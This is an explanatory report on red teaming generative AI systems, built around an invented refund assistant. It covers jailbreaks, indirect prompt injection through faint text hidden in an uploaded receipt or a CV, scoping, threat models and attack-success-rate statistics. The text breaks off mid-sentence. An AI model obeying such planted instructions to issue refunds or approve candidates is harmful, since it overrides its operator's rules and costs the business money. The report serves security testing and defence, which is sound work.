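# Red teaming generative AI models, applications, infrastructure and runtime behaviour

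## The four layers of a generative AI system

Red teaming a generative AI system means attacking it, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails before anyone else does. The people who do this, often with the help of software, are the red team. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from military war games through cybersecurity to AI. The meaning of the term has loosened over that history. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research literature and recent industry exercises, and found that significant questions remained about what the term means and how the new practice relates to the long-standing work of security teams.

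Part of the confusion is over what is being attacked. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes red teaming as a way of finding vulnerabilities in generative models, in which testers send a model a range of prompts and see whether it returns harmful content. That is a fair description of one kind of red teaming, but the customers of a shop or a bank rarely deal with a model directly. They use a product that contains a model, runs on somebody's servers and connects to staff and other software, and an attacker can target any of these. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* objects that current efforts focus too narrowly on the model and neglect the rest.

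### From a model to a system in use

A generative model is a program that has learned from a very large set of examples to produce new text, images, sound or code. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses all the text so far to compute how likely each possible next token is, then software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers first train the model on broad data and then fine-tune it, which teaches it, among other things, to refuse certain requests.

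A jailbreak is an input, sometimes a simple one, that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's red team, describes a model that accepted text and images. The model usually refused text requests for illegal content but often complied when testers overlaid the instructions on an image.

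An application is what a developer builds around the model to make it do a particular job. One example, invented along with all its figures, is an online shop's refund assistant. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and uploads a photograph and a receipt. The assistant reads the message and the files, looks up the shop's help pages and the order record, and either explains why no refund is due or issues one of up to $100. A member of staff decides on anything above that.

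The model alone could do very little of this, because it has no access to the order or the shop's policy. The application supplies a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the customer's words. It also supplies retrieval, in which software fetches relevant help pages and order records and adds them to the model's input. Finally, it supplies tools, which are functions such as "issue a refund" that software runs when the model's output calls for them. Because the model chooses and carries out a series of such actions, the assistant is an agent. The developer may also add guardrails, which are filters or rules outside the model that block or change inputs, outputs or actions. One example is a check that stops any automatic refund above $100 whatever the model has written, as opposed to a sentence in the system prompt asking the model to stay below $100.

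The system prompt, the customer's message, the receipt and the help page all reach the model as one run of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, traces many of the weaknesses of such applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or the result of a tool. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve it.

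David C, who works on platform security at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, refers in his title to SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers learned to prevent it properly because a database engine can keep commands and values apart. He argues that language models have no similar separation, since a model only ever predicts the next token, and he thinks a complete fix may never come. He advises assuming that the model will sometimes follow the wrong text, and asking what an attacker could do with direct access to its tools, because that determines how much damage is possible.

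One piece of text can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, but the refund assistant shows why the difference matters. Its job is to issue refunds, which models are not trained to refuse. If a stranger's text gets it to issue a refund wrongly, the text has overridden the shop's instructions without having to overcome the model's safety training. A model with an excellent record against jailbreaks could still lose the shop a lot of money this way.

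Infrastructure is the machinery on which the model and application run: servers, model files, software packages, credentials, networks and storage. Its weaknesses are often old-fashioned. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a video-processing service built on generative AI and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common package for handling video. An attacker could have used a specially made video file to make the service send requests to internal resources that outsiders should never reach. The remedy was to update the package and run it in an isolated environment; changing the model would not have helped. They also mention an attack on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot that did not rely on a flaw in the model either. An eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from the lengths of the tokens.

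Runtime behaviour is what the system does in operation, with real users, data, tools and other software. Some failures appear only at this layer. An employee who has approved two hundred good recommendations may not read the next one closely. Two AI components that are tolerable on their own may pass an error back and forth and enlarge it. Not every such failure needs an attacker. The Microsoft team also plays ordinary users who run into trouble by accident, and has held long conversations with a chatbot while playing a person in distress.

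### The OWASP Guide and its names

This division into four layers comes from the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, which the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) released in January 2025. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. The Guide uses different names for the layers in its summary and in its blueprint, the chapter that contains the checklists.

| Summary of the Guide | Blueprint of the Guide | Name from here on |
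|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Model | Model |
| Implementation testing | Implementation | Application |
| Infrastructure assessment | System | Infrastructure |
| Runtime behavior analysis | Runtime / Human & Agentic evaluation | Runtime behaviour |

The third row is awkward because the blueprint's "System" covers more than infrastructure. It includes servers and the software supply chain, but also the effects of the model's output on other components, and even input filters and retrieval, which the Implementation phase has already covered. This report uses "infrastructure" because it is narrower and clearer, and assigns filters, retrieval and output handling to the application. The blueprint puts malware in model files under Model, but this report treats model files as infrastructure because a poisoned file threatens the server that loads it, however well the model behaves.

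The four layers are objects of testing rather than stages in a timetable. Under the Guide, teams spread the work over a system's life, checking a model's origin when the organisation acquires it and attacking the running service much later. The Guide is less detailed than its reputation might suggest. OWASP (2025) announced it as a "structured, risk-based methodology", but a note inside more accurately describes it as "a concise list of techniques rather than fully fleshed-out methodologies". A typical checklist entry is a phrase of about six words, with no set-up, number of tries or criterion for failure. The Guide remains useful for identifying where to test, and OWASP has since added a fuller Manual with eight phases, which it lists under *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*.

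### Benchmarks and penetration tests

Benchmarking is one of two related practices that can be mistaken for red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing models, with the same questions and scoring for all of them, so anyone can compare their scores. But it can only test for harms that somebody has already thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues wanted to know whether a new model could talk people into a scam from start to finish, which the existing notions of harm in benchmark datasets did not cover. They jailbroke the model, gave it material on persuasion and connected it to speech recognition and a synthetic voice, creating a scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. Once red teaming has uncovered a harm in this way, a benchmark can be written for it.

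A benchmark also doesn't account for how a model is used. The same model might help one customer write a short story and summarise patient records for another. Its general safety score would be the same for both uses, even though the possible harm differs.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated red teaming blurs the line between red teaming and benchmarking. The software sends prepared attacks in bulk and reports an attack success rate, the share of attack goals it reached, which looks much like a benchmark score. Perhaps the most useful way to distinguish the two is to check whether the attack can change. A tool that adapts its next attempt to the last reply is still red teaming, while a fixed list of prompts that runs the same way against every model is a benchmark, even if it is sold as red teaming.

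A penetration test is a search for ways into a computer system. The tester might try to read restricted data or take over an administrator's account, and it is usually clear whether the attempt succeeded. Work on the infrastructure layer is largely penetration testing, and a red team that skips it to focus on the model will miss the outdated video package. But penetration tests don't look for harm that occurs without a break-in. A chatbot can give a desperate person terrible advice, or the refund assistant can pay someone with a convincing story, even when every login is valid and no server has been compromised. The Guide therefore asks red teams to take the role of the affected user as well as that of the adversary.

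### Why one run settles little

A tester who finds a conventional security flaw can usually reproduce it. Reproducing an attack on a generative model often fails, because the software that picks each token commonly does so partly at random, weighted by the probabilities the model computed. The model can refuse a request and then comply with the same input five minutes later.

Suppose an attack succeeds against the refund assistant in 5% of attempts. A single test would then miss the vulnerability 95% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. One clean test is therefore weak evidence that the assistant is safe, especially since a fraudster can try again. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, similarly concluded from its experiments on hijacked agents that repeated attempts may give more realistic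 results than single ones.

A single failure is more informative than a single pass because it proves that the failure can happen. For some outcomes, that is enough to act on. The Guide says that one successful prompt injection may indicate a vulnerability, but recommends further attempts to see whether the result is reproducible. One bad reply doesn't show how often the failure occurs, and Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testers often cannot tell why a prompt worked or which other prompts would do the same.

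Some harms can be shown only with many outputs. When the Microsoft team tested an image generator for gender bias, it wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their sex, sent each prompt fifty times and labelled the pictures by hand. If hardly any of the fifty pictures of a boss showed a woman, that would be good evidence of bias. The Guide also points out that if a model is normally right a little over 90% of the time, a wrong answer during a test may come from the attack or be one of the model's usual errors.

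### One planted document

In the shop example, a customer wants a refund for an order that is well past the return date. He uploads a PDF receipt that contains, in type too faint for a person to notice, an instruction for the assistant to treat the purchase as approved. This counts as indirect prompt injection because the text arrives in a document. Vassilev and colleagues draw the line slightly differently, contrasting indirect injection with input that the user provides. The mechanism is the same under either definition, but theirs makes this case borderline because the user is also the attacker.

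The infrastructure handles the file first, using a software package to convert the PDF to text so the model can read it. If that package is old, a malformed file may let an attacker target the server directly, without needing the faint passage.

If the conversion works normally, the passage enters the model's input alongside the shop's rules and the order record. The red team can test the model alone, with many repetitions and wordings, to see whether it follows the rules or the receipt. The result will probably be a rate at which it follows the receipt.

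If the model does follow the receipt and calls the refund tool, the outcome depends on the application. If the tool looks up the purchase date itself and rejects late returns, the worst result is a false promise in the chat window. If the tool relies on the model's output instead, the shop can lose up to $100. The planted text may also get the model to exceed that limit if it exists only as a sentence in the system prompt. The last barrier is then part of the infrastructure, the credential that the tool uses to log in to the payment service. The fraud can become serious if that credential permits refunds of any size.

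Now suppose the limit is a real guardrail and the order was for $400. The case goes to a member of staff who has forty others waiting (both numbers are invented). She reads the assistant's summary, which describes the receipt as valid and the order as eligible, and approves the refund without opening the PDF. The passage would be invisible to her even if she opened it. This failure belongs to runtime behaviour, and a test that stopped at the refund tool would have recorded the defence as successful. Runtime behaviour also includes whether anyone notices when the customer comes back the next week with a second account and a second receipt.

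Different people are responsible for the repairs. The model's developer can train it to give less weight to instructions inside documents, which should lower the rate, but not to zero. The shop's programmers can put the date check into the refund tool, its administrators can update the converter and narrow the credential's permissions, and the refund desk can show staff the extracted text beside the summary. On David C's reasoning, the date check and the credential should come first, because they work regardless of what the model writes.

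## Setting the scope and the threat model

Even in a small assistant, one customer with a doctored receipt had a route through all four layers. No red team has time to test every such route, so before attacking anything, the team and the system's owner agree on a scope, which is the set of parts and harms they will and won't test. They also agree on a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, with what access and effort, and for what purpose.

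### From a feared harm to a list of tests

Microsoft's red team first identifies the possible damage, then works back along the paths that could lead to it. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from another OWASP project, also puts objectives, an understanding of the system and likely threats before the design of any attack. A team that starts by downloading a collection of known jailbreaks and sending them all will learn which ones work, but perhaps very little about what the shop stands to lose.

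Suppose the shop fears paying refunds it doesn't owe. Money leaves when the payment service receives a valid instruction, which can come from the refund tool, a member of staff, or anyone who has obtained the tool's credential. The team asks what could lead the model to call the refund tool wrongly, such as a false story, hidden text in a receipt, or an altered help page. Larger refunds go to staff for approval, and a misleading summary could lead them to approve one wrongly. The team keeps working back until it reaches something an outsider can access, such as the chat box, the upload button, or the staff login page.

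Choosing an actor shortens this list. An opportunistic customer has one account and a few hours. A fraud ring can open hundreds of accounts and pay a programmer. An employee at the refund desk can already approve refunds, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes that most AI experts fail to consider insiders. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) advises teams to base such profiles on intelligence about real attackers and records of the system's activity. For the shop, that would mean reviewing its past fraud cases before imagining new ones.

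The likely actor often uses less sophisticated attacks than those in research papers. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that Microsoft's team found real attackers tend to prefer simple methods, such as basic prompt injections, to gradient-based attacks, which use a model's internals to calculate how to change an input. The actor may also have an easier way to achieve the same goal. Sinha and colleagues report that critics have faulted jailbreak research for ignoring whether a web search would turn up the same forbidden material. If a fraudster can get money from the shop by telling a sad story over the telephone, they have little reason to learn prompt injection, and the shop should probably look at the telephone line first.

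The team then decides what access the actor starts with and assigns each route to a layer. It uses the layers to identify the skills it needs, such as someone who knows servers to test a route that uses a stolen credential, or someone to sit at the refund desk and watch for the route that relies on the hurried clerk. If a route crosses several layers, as the receipt did, the team lists them all, because a barrier at any of them might stop the attack.

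Microsoft's team describes what it tests in five parts, which it calls an ontology: the system, the actor, the tactics, techniques and procedures, the weakness, and the impact. Tactics are the broad stages of an attack, techniques are the methods used within them, and procedures are the exact steps needed to repeat it. In the receipt case, the system is the assistant with its refund tool and the actor is the late customer. The technique is indirect prompt injection, the weakness is that the tool accepts the purchase date from the model without checking it, and the impact is a loss of up to $100. Separating the technique from the weakness is useful because different wording may exploit the same weakness later, so a developer who blocks only the first wording has fixed very little.

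The actor in this scheme can be an everyday user. For example, a customer sends a blurred photograph of her broken kettle, the model wrongly classifies the kettle as undamaged, and she loses a refund she was owed. Nobody attacked the system, but the case still involves a weakness and an impact that the team can test for. The scheme draws on the Microsoft team's experience, which by October 2024 included over 80 operations on more than 100 products.

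### How much the red team knows at the start

Testers usually distinguish three levels of knowledge. In a black-box test, the team gets what an outsider would have, which for the shop is a customer account and the chat window. In a grey-box test, it also gets some inside material, such as the system prompt and a list of tools. In a white-box test, it gets everything the owner has, including code and settings. This includes the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) only if the owner holds them, and a shop that rents its model from a developer does not.

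In an assumed-breach test, the owner gives the red team access as well as information. The team receives something a real attacker would have to steal, such as a staff login or the refund tool's credential, and tests how far it can get with it.

| Starting point | What it costs | What it tends to find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inside knowledge | Little preparation, many hours of probing | What a stranger can do with an ordinary account | Weaknesses behind a filter that held during the test |
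| Partial knowledge | A briefing and a few documents | Routes through tools and retrieval that a stranger finds slowly | Flaws in parts nobody described |
| Full access | Expert time, and trusting the team with code and secrets | Causes of failures, and rare failures | Whether an outsider could find the flaw |
| Assumed breach | Preparing the foothold and supervising its use | How far damage spreads after a break-in | How likely the break-in was |

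A black-box test is less realistic than it looks, because a real attacker can spend months on work for which the red team has perhaps two weeks. Giving the team the system prompt can make up for some of that difference, since a patient outsider might eventually extract it. For a model whose parameters anyone can download, full access is the realistic choice. Sinha and colleagues point out that attackers have the same access to such a model, and that the developer can't repair copies already released.

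In the public exercises that Feffer and Sinha surveyed, most testers, including experts, reached the model through an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. Some experts received a version without guardrails. Testing that version can show what the model would do if someone got past the guardrails, but not whether anyone would. A company that reports the result should say which version its testers had.

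Knowing more about a system can also make a team less inventive. In *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), a university researcher says that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for bugs in that training, and so run into the defences the developers prepared. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible. An easy precaution is to have some of the team use the system before anyone reads the documentation.

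### The eight phases of the OWASP Manual

OWASP's GenAI Red Teaming Manual puts these decisions at the start of a longer procedure. OWASP lists it as version 1.0. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the Manual, described its eight phases on July 1, 2026, when the draft was open for public comment:

1. **Planning and scoping.** The team sets objectives, gathers the skills it needs and agrees on rules of engagement.
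2. **Reconnaissance and fingerprinting.** Testers gather information about the target's design and defences. They may infer which family of model it uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests.
3. **Surface mapping.** They chart every point where someone can reach or influence the system, then lay published lists of threats over the map to produce a test plan.
4. **Exploitation.** They carry out the attacks, from prompt injection and jailbreaks to poisoned training data and copying the model.
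5. **Persistence and escalation.** They check whether a compromise outlasts the chat session, for instance in an agent's memory, and whether it opens up restricted actions.
6. **Post-exploitation and impact.** They work out what data leaked, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is.
7. **Evaluation and reporting.** They score the results reproducibly and explain them to executives, engineers and compliance staff.
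8. **Post-engagement and remediation.** They write a means of detection for each confirmed exploit and add the attack to the tests that run after every change.

NeuralTrust has an interest in praising the Manual, whose appendix features one of the company's jailbreak techniques, but NeuralTrust's count of phases matches OWASP's. Version 1.0 of the Manual appears to be current, though the text may still change. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) didn't mention a revised Manual when it announced new resources on September 2.

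In this sequence, the team writes the concrete test plan in the third phase and bases it on a map of the system, whereas Microsoft's team starts from the potential harms. A map shows the entry points but not which of them lead to anything valuable, and a list of harms can miss an entry point that nobody remembered. A team can draw up both and compare them. An entry point that leads to no serious harm can wait. If the map shows no route to a serious harm, either the system is well built or the map is incomplete, and it is safer to assume the map is incomplete.

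A team might check its map against a threat list such as OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. Contributors to the 2026 edition drew on thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the project, says expert judgment and the incident record match most clearly on excessive agency, now third on the list. A system has excessive agency when it has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. An assistant that can pay out money is an obvious candidate, so the shop has good reason to test the refund tool's permissions early. However, the ranking doesn't identify the shop's own fraudsters.

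### The dispute over breadth

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues for a much wider scope than most teams use. It splits a system's life into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The red team asks questions at each one. At inception it might ask whether the problem needs AI at all, and at retirement what happens to the stored data. For the shop, someone would have asked whether a plain web form could handle most refunds before anyone wrote a system prompt, because that sort of decision is harder to change once the product is finished.

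The paper's criticism that red teaming focuses too much on models applies to some teams more than others. According to SC Media, 45% of the products that Microsoft's team tested were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins (add-ons that connect a model to other software) and 15% were copilots (assistants built into other products). These figures are limited evidence against the criticism, because they come from one company that sells many applications and don't show how much effort went into the software around each model.

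Feffer and Sinha worry about nearly the opposite problem: "red teaming" already covers so much that people can use the term to reassure others without committing to anything. In the six exercises they examined, broad aims such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones. Developers hoped that broad aims would produce varied attacks, but some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Specific examples of the testers' findings became public in only half of the exercises.

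They conclude that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a show of protection. This verdict is milder than it sounds, because they accept that companies may be using red teaming well in private, and six publicly reported exercises could hardly rule that out. They propose questions to answer before, during and after a test, such as which version of the model the team is testing and with which guardrails, how much risk is acceptable, whether the testers' resources resemble the adversary's, and who will fix the problems found.

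These two criticisms conflict. If a planning meeting and a data-deletion policy both count as red teaming, a company's claim to have red-teamed its product means even less than it did. The conflict mostly goes away if the programme as a whole is broad but each exercise within it is precise. A company can question a project from inception to retirement and still require each test to specify an impact, an actor and a layer.

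Sinha and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with Feffer and Sinha's, propose taking that precision from cybersecurity. They treat AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming and cite a review of 99 AI red teaming papers and 69 cyber red teaming papers. All the AI papers reported exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported preparatory work with the system's owner, scanning or exploiting ordinary software. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because a researcher publishing a new jailbreak has little reason to describe the planning.

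They would mainly borrow the rules of engagement, a prior agreement on scope, threat model, forbidden actions, legal protection and disclosure. The owner states which threats it cares about and protects testers who act in good faith, while the testers stay within the agreed limits and report what they find.

Opponents reply that AI differs in kind from other software, and that the wrong structure will hold the field back while it is changing quickly. Some of them want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate rewards for finding them. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest path, whether or not it runs through the AI, and that components which are safe alone can be unsafe together. This answer is convincing where there is an attacker, but it helps less with the customer and her blurred photograph. Sinha and colleagues admit that cyber red teams have traditionally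 dealt with harm to organisations, and they would bring in psychologists and other specialists for harm to people. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, which also proposes borrowing from cybersecurity, acknowledges that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to systems that behave probabilistically. The agreements and attacker profiles seem likely to transfer, but the traditional list of harms is too short.

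### What organisations let red teams test

Red teams can't always choose their scope. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it, and many had limited say over scope. Eleven said red teaming starts after developers have built the software, and four said it happens just before public release. By then, a serious finding requires expensive rework and delays the launch.

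One contractor and his colleagues, testing weather prediction software, got into the back end and paused sensors linked to the AI. Managers ordered them to stop because they wanted the blue team, the defenders, to win. Another contractor said his boss had hinted at the same thing on the fifth day of testing.

Other teams worked from lists of words. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat them. Testers at a social media company divided up a set of keywords and discussed nothing else. Testers who rely on such a list adopt someone else's threat model, and a badly misleading answer passes if it contains none of the listed words. An engineer at an e-commerce firm explained minimal compliance by saying that the firm wanted to avoid being the worst in its industry on AI safety and would aim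 for second worst.

Ren and colleagues asked the red teamers whom they were trying to protect and got vague answers, ranging from teenagers to "only consumers" of one platform. Staffing also limited the red teamers. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team.

The study can't show how common these problems are. Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and their contacts, more than half had less than a year's experience, and the keyword lists partly reflect Chinese regulation. But companies everywhere face launch dates and the cost of late changes, and under that pressure a team will drift towards harms that are easy to find and cheap to fix. It helps to agree in writing, before the first attack, who may stop the test and on what grounds, and which findings would delay the launch. A manager can still decide that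 the defenders should win, but would have to record that decision under their own name.

### A one-page plan for the refund assistant

The shop's plan, invented like the rest of the example, has three impacts.

| Feared impact | Actor | Starting access | Routes to test, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop pays refunds it doesn't owe | A customer past the return date, with one account and a free evening | Partial knowledge: an account, the system prompt and the list of tools | **Model:** follows text hidden in a receipt. **Application:** the refund tool trusts the model for the purchase date. **Infrastructure:** the tool's credential allows refunds of any size. **Runtime behaviour:** staff approve from the summary alone |
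| A stranger learns a customer's address | Someone looking for a particular person whose name he knows | No inside knowledge, then an assumed breach with a staff login | **Application:** the order search doesn't check who is asking. **Infrastructure:** one login opens every stored conversation. **Runtime behaviour:** nobody notices a login reading hundreds of orders |
| An honest customer doesn't get a refund she is owed | An ordinary customer with a blurred photograph and shaky English | No inside knowledge: an account | **Model:** misreads the picture or the message. **Application:** retrieval fetches last year's returns policy. **Runtime behaviour:** she gives up before reaching a member of staff |

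Below the table, the shop notes the versions of the model, system prompt and help pages, since a change to any of them can make a finding out of date. The team will test a copy of the assistant with fake payments. It will not attack the payment company's servers, because the shop has no right to authorise that. Two testers have ten days to do the work. The head of the refund desk can halt it if it affects a real customer, but not because the launch is close.

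Testing for the third impact also provides a check on fixes for the first. The quickest way to stop undeserved refunds is to make the assistant stricter with everyone, which would improve the fraud results but also deny more refunds to honest customers. The testers therefore run both sets of tests on the same version of the assistant and repeat both after every fix.

The plan leaves out the fraud ring and the dishonest employee because nearly all of the shop's past cases involved single customers, and ten days is too short to cover every type of attacker. If a batch of new accounts starts making claims for the same model of kettle, the next plan will include the fraud ring.

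## Deciding what counts as success and how many attempts to make

The shop's plan lists three harms and the routes that could lead to them, but it doesn't define what a tester must see to record a success or set how many times to try each route. Suppose the assistant reads a doctored receipt and tells the customer that his refund is approved, but the refund tool checks the date and issues no refund. A team testing for false promises would record a success. A team testing for lost money would record a failure, but would change it to a success if a refund went through once in forty more attempts.

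### What an attack success rate counts

The name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper by Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and four colleagues at Microsoft, points out that published rates usually give the share of goals that testers reached, not the share of individual attacks that succeeded. A goal might be a refund on one particular late order. OWASP's Guide, by contrast, defines the rate as the percentage of adversarial inputs that succeed. If testers make twenty attempts at each of ten goals and succeed once on each of four goals, the rate is 40% by goals and 2% by inputs.

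A rate means little until the team has settled five things. The shop's choices here are invented.

| Part of the rate | What the team has to settle | The shop's choice for undeserved refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Which outcome counts as the harm | The shop pays out on an order past its return date |
| Set of goals | What attackers might want, and in what mix | Forty late orders modelled on past fraud cases |
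| Conditions | Versions, settings and what the testers know | The launch version, one customer account, a known system prompt |
| Attempt budget | How many tries each goal gets, and how they combine | Twenty tries, of which one has to succeed |
| Judge | Who or what decides whether a try succeeded | The log of the test payment service, checked against order dates |

The criterion, which defines what the team counts as success, is easy to confuse with the judge, which is how the team decides whether an attempt met the criterion. The judge may be wrong. For undeserved refunds, its verdict closely matches the criterion because the log shows whether money moved. For the honest customer with the blurred photograph, somebody has to read the conversation and decide whether the assistant really turned her away.

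A team also needs to state how it combines attempts. Suppose it has three wordings, and each works on a different third of the goals. If a goal counts as reached when any wording works, the success rate is 100%. If the team reports only its best single wording, the rate is 33%. Researchers have used the label "Top-1" for both. It also matters whether the team tuned the wordings on the same goals it then scored, since those wordings may do worse on new goals.

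### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* uses a medical trial to illustrate the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for two years, and 40% of patients on the old one survive for three. These figures don't show that the new treatment is better, and adding more patients wouldn't help, because the two percentages measure different things.

According to the paper, two rates can be compared if the quantities behind them are comparable (conceptual coherence) and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Two-year and three-year survival rates, for example, lack conceptual coherence because they cover different periods. A rate isn't valid if the goals don't represent the harm in question or if the judge gets too many cases wrong.

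Unsuitable goals are surprisingly common. Junjie Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were meant to break AI companies' usage policies, ten for each of 16 categories. Between 31% and 52% of them succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the model. Chouldechova's team found that some of the prompts asked for things the policies allow, such as tips for using adult dating apps, so a model can score badly on this test by being helpful. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two.

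Comparing one kind of harm with another is harder still, because the prompts for one may be better attacks. If the shop's testers write crude prompts about refunds and ingenious ones about customers' addresses, the assistant will look worse at protecting addresses. The comparison would make sense if the testers drew their goals from real customers' requests, in the same proportions. But it would then show how often each harm arises in ordinary use, not how well the assistant resists a determined attacker.

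### What a larger attempt budget does

The earlier calculation for fifty tries at a 5% weakness works for any success rate and number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Chance of success per attempt | 15 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
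| 0.1% | 1.5% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 14% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 54% | 92% | Almost 100% |

OWASP's Guide gives the example of a prompt that succeeds after 15 attempts, which a team should flag as potentially vulnerable. If a team used that illustrative number as its limit, it would have a 46% chance of missing a prompt that succeeds 5% of the time. A 95% chance of catching such a prompt takes 59 attempts, or 299 if the prompt succeeds 1% of the time.

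Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat for their own jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, against 0.31 for a well-known one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Greedy Coordinate Gradient adds a string of characters to the prompt and improves it over 500 steps, and the researchers collected one response per prompt using the final string. Their own method left the prompt alone and varied the settings that govern how software picks each token. For each prompt, they tried 49 settings, collected eight responses under each, and had a scoring model pick the most promising of the 392 responses for the judge.

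*Comparison requires valid measurement* objects that the comparison uses the best of 392 responses for Generation Exploitation but only one response for the rival attack. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response would almost always count as a failure with one response and as a success with 392. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 measured this way can't show that it is. A fairer test would also give the rival 392 attempts, using the strings it produced along the way.

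Chouldechova's team then repeated part of the experiment, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of the 49 settings. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly every setting, so the choice of setting made little difference on average. However, the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

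Their other rerun used no jailbreak. They sent Chu's 160 prompts unchanged to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a very random sampling setting, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and many had scored below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. The 83% also doesn't show how dangerous the model was, because many of the prompts were harmless. But it suggests that testers should check how often plain repetition succeeds before crediting a high success rate to a clever method. Llama 2 is an old model, but repeated attempts can raise the success rate on any model whose replies vary.

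### Goals that differ in difficulty

The formula works for one goal at a time and goes wrong if a team uses an average over many goals as p. Suppose testers try each of 100 goals once and succeed on five. If every goal has a 5% chance of success, 50 attempts at each would reach about 92 of them. If five goals always succeed and the other 95 never do, 50 attempts at each would still reach only five. A single round of attempts can't distinguish these cases.

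Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by estimating how the chance of success varies across goals. They make a moderate number of attempts at each goal, count the successes, and fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large budgets, if a share R of goals has been achieved after n attempts at each, the share still not achieved after N attempts is about (1 − R)·(n/N)^c, where c comes from the fitted curve.

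If attackers reached 30% of goals after 100 attempts per goal and c were 0.4 (both figures are invented), about 0.7 × 0.1^0.4, or 28%, of goals would remain unreached after 1,000 attempts, so attackers would have reached 72%. Assuming that all goals were equally hard would give a prediction of 97%. Feng and colleagues tested predictions of the rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per goal, and their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The fitted curve describes one set of goals with one attack, one model and one judge, so a team can't apply it to another product.

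The same study also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes random changes to the prompt did worse than a rival method on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. An organization that wants to know which attack to worry about therefore has to decide how persistent it expects its attacker to be.

Testers can take that number from the threat model. The shop's late customer has one account and a free evening, so twenty receipts is a plausible limit, while a fraud ring with a script could send thousands. The testers may still need far more than twenty attempts to estimate p, which they can then use to calculate the customer's chance of succeeding within twenty. If the shop locks an account after five rejected claims, the customer won't get twenty attempts. If he learns from each refusal, the attempts are no longer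 independent and the formula understates his chances.

It helps to run a fixed number of attempts and log every one, including those after the first success. Testers can't calculate the success rate for a smaller number of attempts from a log that records only whether they eventually succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that, without such detailed records, comparisons are often impossible to correct afterwards.

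### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Reading thousands of replies is slow, so most large tests use a language model as the judge. Two numbers describe its mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. If α is the true attack success rate for single attempts, the expected measured rate is

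TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Suppose attacks truly succeed 2% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed, and the judge correctly flags 18 of them. The other 980 fail, but the judge flags 49 of those as successes. The team therefore reports 67 successes, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the true rate, and 73% of the reported successes are false. Because failures outnumber successes by 49 to 1, even a judge that is respectable by most standards can report more false successes than true ones. The same calculation applies to false alarms in live traffic.

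Solving the equation for α gives a correction:

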